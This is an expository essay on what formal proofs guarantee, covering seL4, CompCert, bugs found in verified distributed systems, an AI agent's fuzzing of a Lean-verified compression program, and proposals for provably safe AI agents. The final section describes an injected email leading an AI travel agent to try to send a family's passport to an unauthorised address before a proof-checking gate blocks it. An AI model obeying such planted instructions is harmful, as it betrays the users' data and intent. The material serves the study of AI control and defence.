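The kernel of an operating system, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is the part with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault there can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in Isabelle that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires.

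The proof uses three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification describes the effect of each request that a program can make, a more detailed version adds the data structures, and the third is the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof shows that each version does only what the one before it permits. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

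The project took about 20 person-years, including work on tools, and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The proof has more than 150 invariants, one of which is that if a program holds permission to reply to a thread (a running task), that thread must be waiting for a reply. Work on invariants took about 80% of the effort in the first of the two main stages. Adding this kind of reply permission changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke several existing invariants and took about a person-year to re-verify.

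Student projects and work on another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the second stage of the verification, which covered that code. The verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or places where the programmers had misread the specification, and some could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since it completed this proof in 2009. In that time, it has found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the code that starts the system. This is the project's own account, but it is consistent with a correct proof whose remaining risk lies in its assumptions. For some configurations, later proofs also cover the machine code and show that programs cannot alter one another's data without permission.

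seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. They include about 340 lines of assembly code in the version for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The project also assumes that no device overwrites the kernel by writing directly to memory. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, and the project acknowledges that this model is incomplete. For example, a program might learn something about a secret from how long an operation takes.

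### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may no longer apply to the program that runs. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq. The main theorem is that, for any source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B,

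Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ∧ B ∉ Wrong → C ⇓ B.

`Comp(S) = OK(C)` means that the compiler accepts S and produces C. `S ⇓ B` means that S has behaviour B, which records the program's inputs and outputs and whether it ends. `Wrong` contains behaviours such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program behaves like the source program if the compiler reports no error and the source program has no behaviour in `Wrong`. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the same specification, so the theorem shows that CompCert never silently produces wrong code, but people have to judge CompCert's usefulness by other means.

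Researchers tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. In a passage that the seL4 project quotes, they report spending about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding the optimisation errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. They did find mistakes in parts that the proof did not cover at the time, such as the code that first reads the source program. They also found that CompCert's formal description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce an invalid instruction even though the proof was correct. The assembler, a separate program, caught the mistake.

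*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where such errors could still arise, including the models of C and of the processor and the way CompCert calls outside programs. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination and Loop-Invariant Code* (2021) also lists the software that turns the verified Coq functions into a running program. Despite these gaps, engineers consider CompCert reliable enough for critical systems, such as the nuclear plant safety controls described in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). Rocq re-checks the proof whenever engineers build CompCert from its source code, and the platform's developers avoid all extensions that the proof doesn't cover.

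### Faults in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. All three systems keep copies of data on several computers. IronFleet uses a version of Paxos, and Verdi uses a version of Raft.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
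|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A server assumed that one read from the network always returned a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success for an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A test asserted a condition that was always true at that point |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, though mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code caused servers to crash or hang. One crash occurred in code generated from a verified function, which ran out of memory for nested function calls when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover this memory limit.

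The other specification bug was in IronFleet. A network may deliver a request twice, so IronFleet's code ensures that the server carries it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require it. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and did not regard the protection as part of the guarantee they had proved. A user who needed the protection would still have had no proof that it worked. Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing specifications by deliberately breaking the code to see whether verification fails.

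Two of the three tool bugs violated the first of Kang and Kim's conditions, because they let incorrect programs pass. The third only stopped verification from running. None of the 16 bugs came from an inconsistent theory. Three prototypes are too few to estimate how common such faults are, but they suggest where testers should look. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a testing kit for the places where verified code meets other components, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

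### A Lean program attacked by an AI agent

Kiran Gopinathan, who reduced the Collatz "disproof" to a small proof of `False`, describes a similar test in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

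Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, Claude, would not know that anyone had verified the program. Claude then ran the program on 105,823,818 automatically generated inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code but found two faults elsewhere.

One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23. A 64-bit computer keeps only the last 64 bits, so it reserves 23 bytes and may then write far more data than fits. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The other fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorem. It used the file size stated in the archive without checking it, and crashed when the stated size of a small file was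 enormous.

The compression theorem would not have ruled out either fault, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and both attacks used a file that someone else had made. The theorem would also hold for a program that left all data unchanged, since "compressing" and "decompressing" would still return the original. Other theorems in lean-zip cover the compression methods. Protection from hostile files requires a further theorem about all possible input files, as well as a reliable runtime.

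### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that no proof could guarantee how a running program will perform. In his view, a theorem can establish what follows from a mathematical description of a program and a machine, but only observation can show whether the physical computer behaves as described.

Several computer scientists replied angrily that Fetzer had misrepresented their aims, since they did not expect a proof to guarantee the behaviour of hardware. The seL4 project agrees with Fetzer about this limit. It states that every proof about a system rests on some assumptions about the physical world, which people must check by other means. It adds that testing cannot protect against faulty hardware or a cosmic ray that changes memory either, and that a short list of specific assumptions is much easier to examine than thousands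 of lines of code.

Fetzer's objection amounts to Kang and Kim's fourth condition. It refutes any claim that a proof alone makes a physical machine safe, but it does not show that proofs have little practical value. Evidence from seL4, CompCert and the distributed systems suggests that proofs greatly reduce errors in the parts they cover and that most remaining faults lie in the assumptions. This helps developers only if they can check those assumptions, as they mostly can for a small kernel.

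### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof or another checkable guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

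These components correspond closely to the conditions for relying on a safety proof. The verifier must be sound, the specification must be right, and the world model must fit reality. The model for an operating-system kernel describes a processor designed to follow exact rules, while the model for a general AI system might have to include people, economies and living things.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the most serious threats, such as an engineered virus, involve systems far too complex to model in the detail that a strong guarantee requires. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the current state of those systems accurately enough. A guarantee about a physical device would also need continuing inspections, because somebody could alter the device after the proof. Dickson doubted that AI would help enough with these problems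 before dangerous systems arrived.

A defender can answer that a model only has to include everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will. In the payment example, the model could let a hotel charge any amount up to an agreed maximum, and a proof that covers every such charge needs no theory of how hotels set prices. It is hard, though, to include every real possibility without including so many that the system can do nothing useful. A model in which any DNA sequence might be harmful would be cautious enough, but it would also rule out making insulin. Dickson's objection is therefore strong against guarantees about biology or society but weak against guarantees about a budget or access to files.

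### Proofs about software and agents in 2026

By autumn 2026, companies were investing in the software part of this programme. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that several start-ups, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hoped to verify ordinary programs with AI and Lean. Experts can take years to verify a program by hand, and the companies hope to reduce this to hours or days. Metz notes that someone still has to specify what each program should do, and that users may expose problems its designers did not foresee. Faster verification would make projects such as seL4 cheaper, but it would not resolve Dickson's objection, which is about models of the physical world.

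Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply proofs to AI agents in a way that needs no proof about the agent itself. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that it is safe. As Leroy explains, the recipient has to trust only the program that checks the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues require a proof for each action instead. Their system works as follows:

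1. The parties write a contract with exact clauses that must hold at all times.
2. The agent asks to use a tool, for example to book a hotel.
3. A separate program, the Airlock, works out what the agent must prove from the contract, the models of the tools and the information that the agent is allowed to see.
4. The agent submits a proof in Lean that the action will respect every clause, whatever response the tool gives.
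5. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

The clauses serve as an invariant. The agent has to prove that its proposed next step preserves the invariant, but not that every possible step does. If it can't find a proof, it must choose another action.

In their main example, a travel agency's AI agent plans a trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, including fees, and may send the passport only to the designated consulate. The budget clause counts all the money the agent has committed, including money that hotels have not yet charged, so it has the same role as `spent + held` in the payment program. An email then tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to obey, but it can't prove that this address is permitted, so the Airlock blocks the action without having to recognise the email as an attack.

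Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for every agent, even a malicious one, under assumptions about the rest of the system. Their Lean formalization of the framework so far covers only one agent working under one contract. Users still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software, the descriptions of what the tools do and the contract's wording. For example, the contract lets the agent book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The parties agree in advance that an AI model will give this rating, and the rating counts as true even if the rooms are terrible.

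Dickson's objection has less force in this setting because designers can make the world fit the model. If a proof assumes that a hotel never charges more than the booked amount, a payment company can refuse any larger charge. A contract could also forbid an agent from ordering DNA sequences on a list of dangerous ones, and the agent could easily prove that an order complies. But biologists would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and a harmful sequence they missed would pass.
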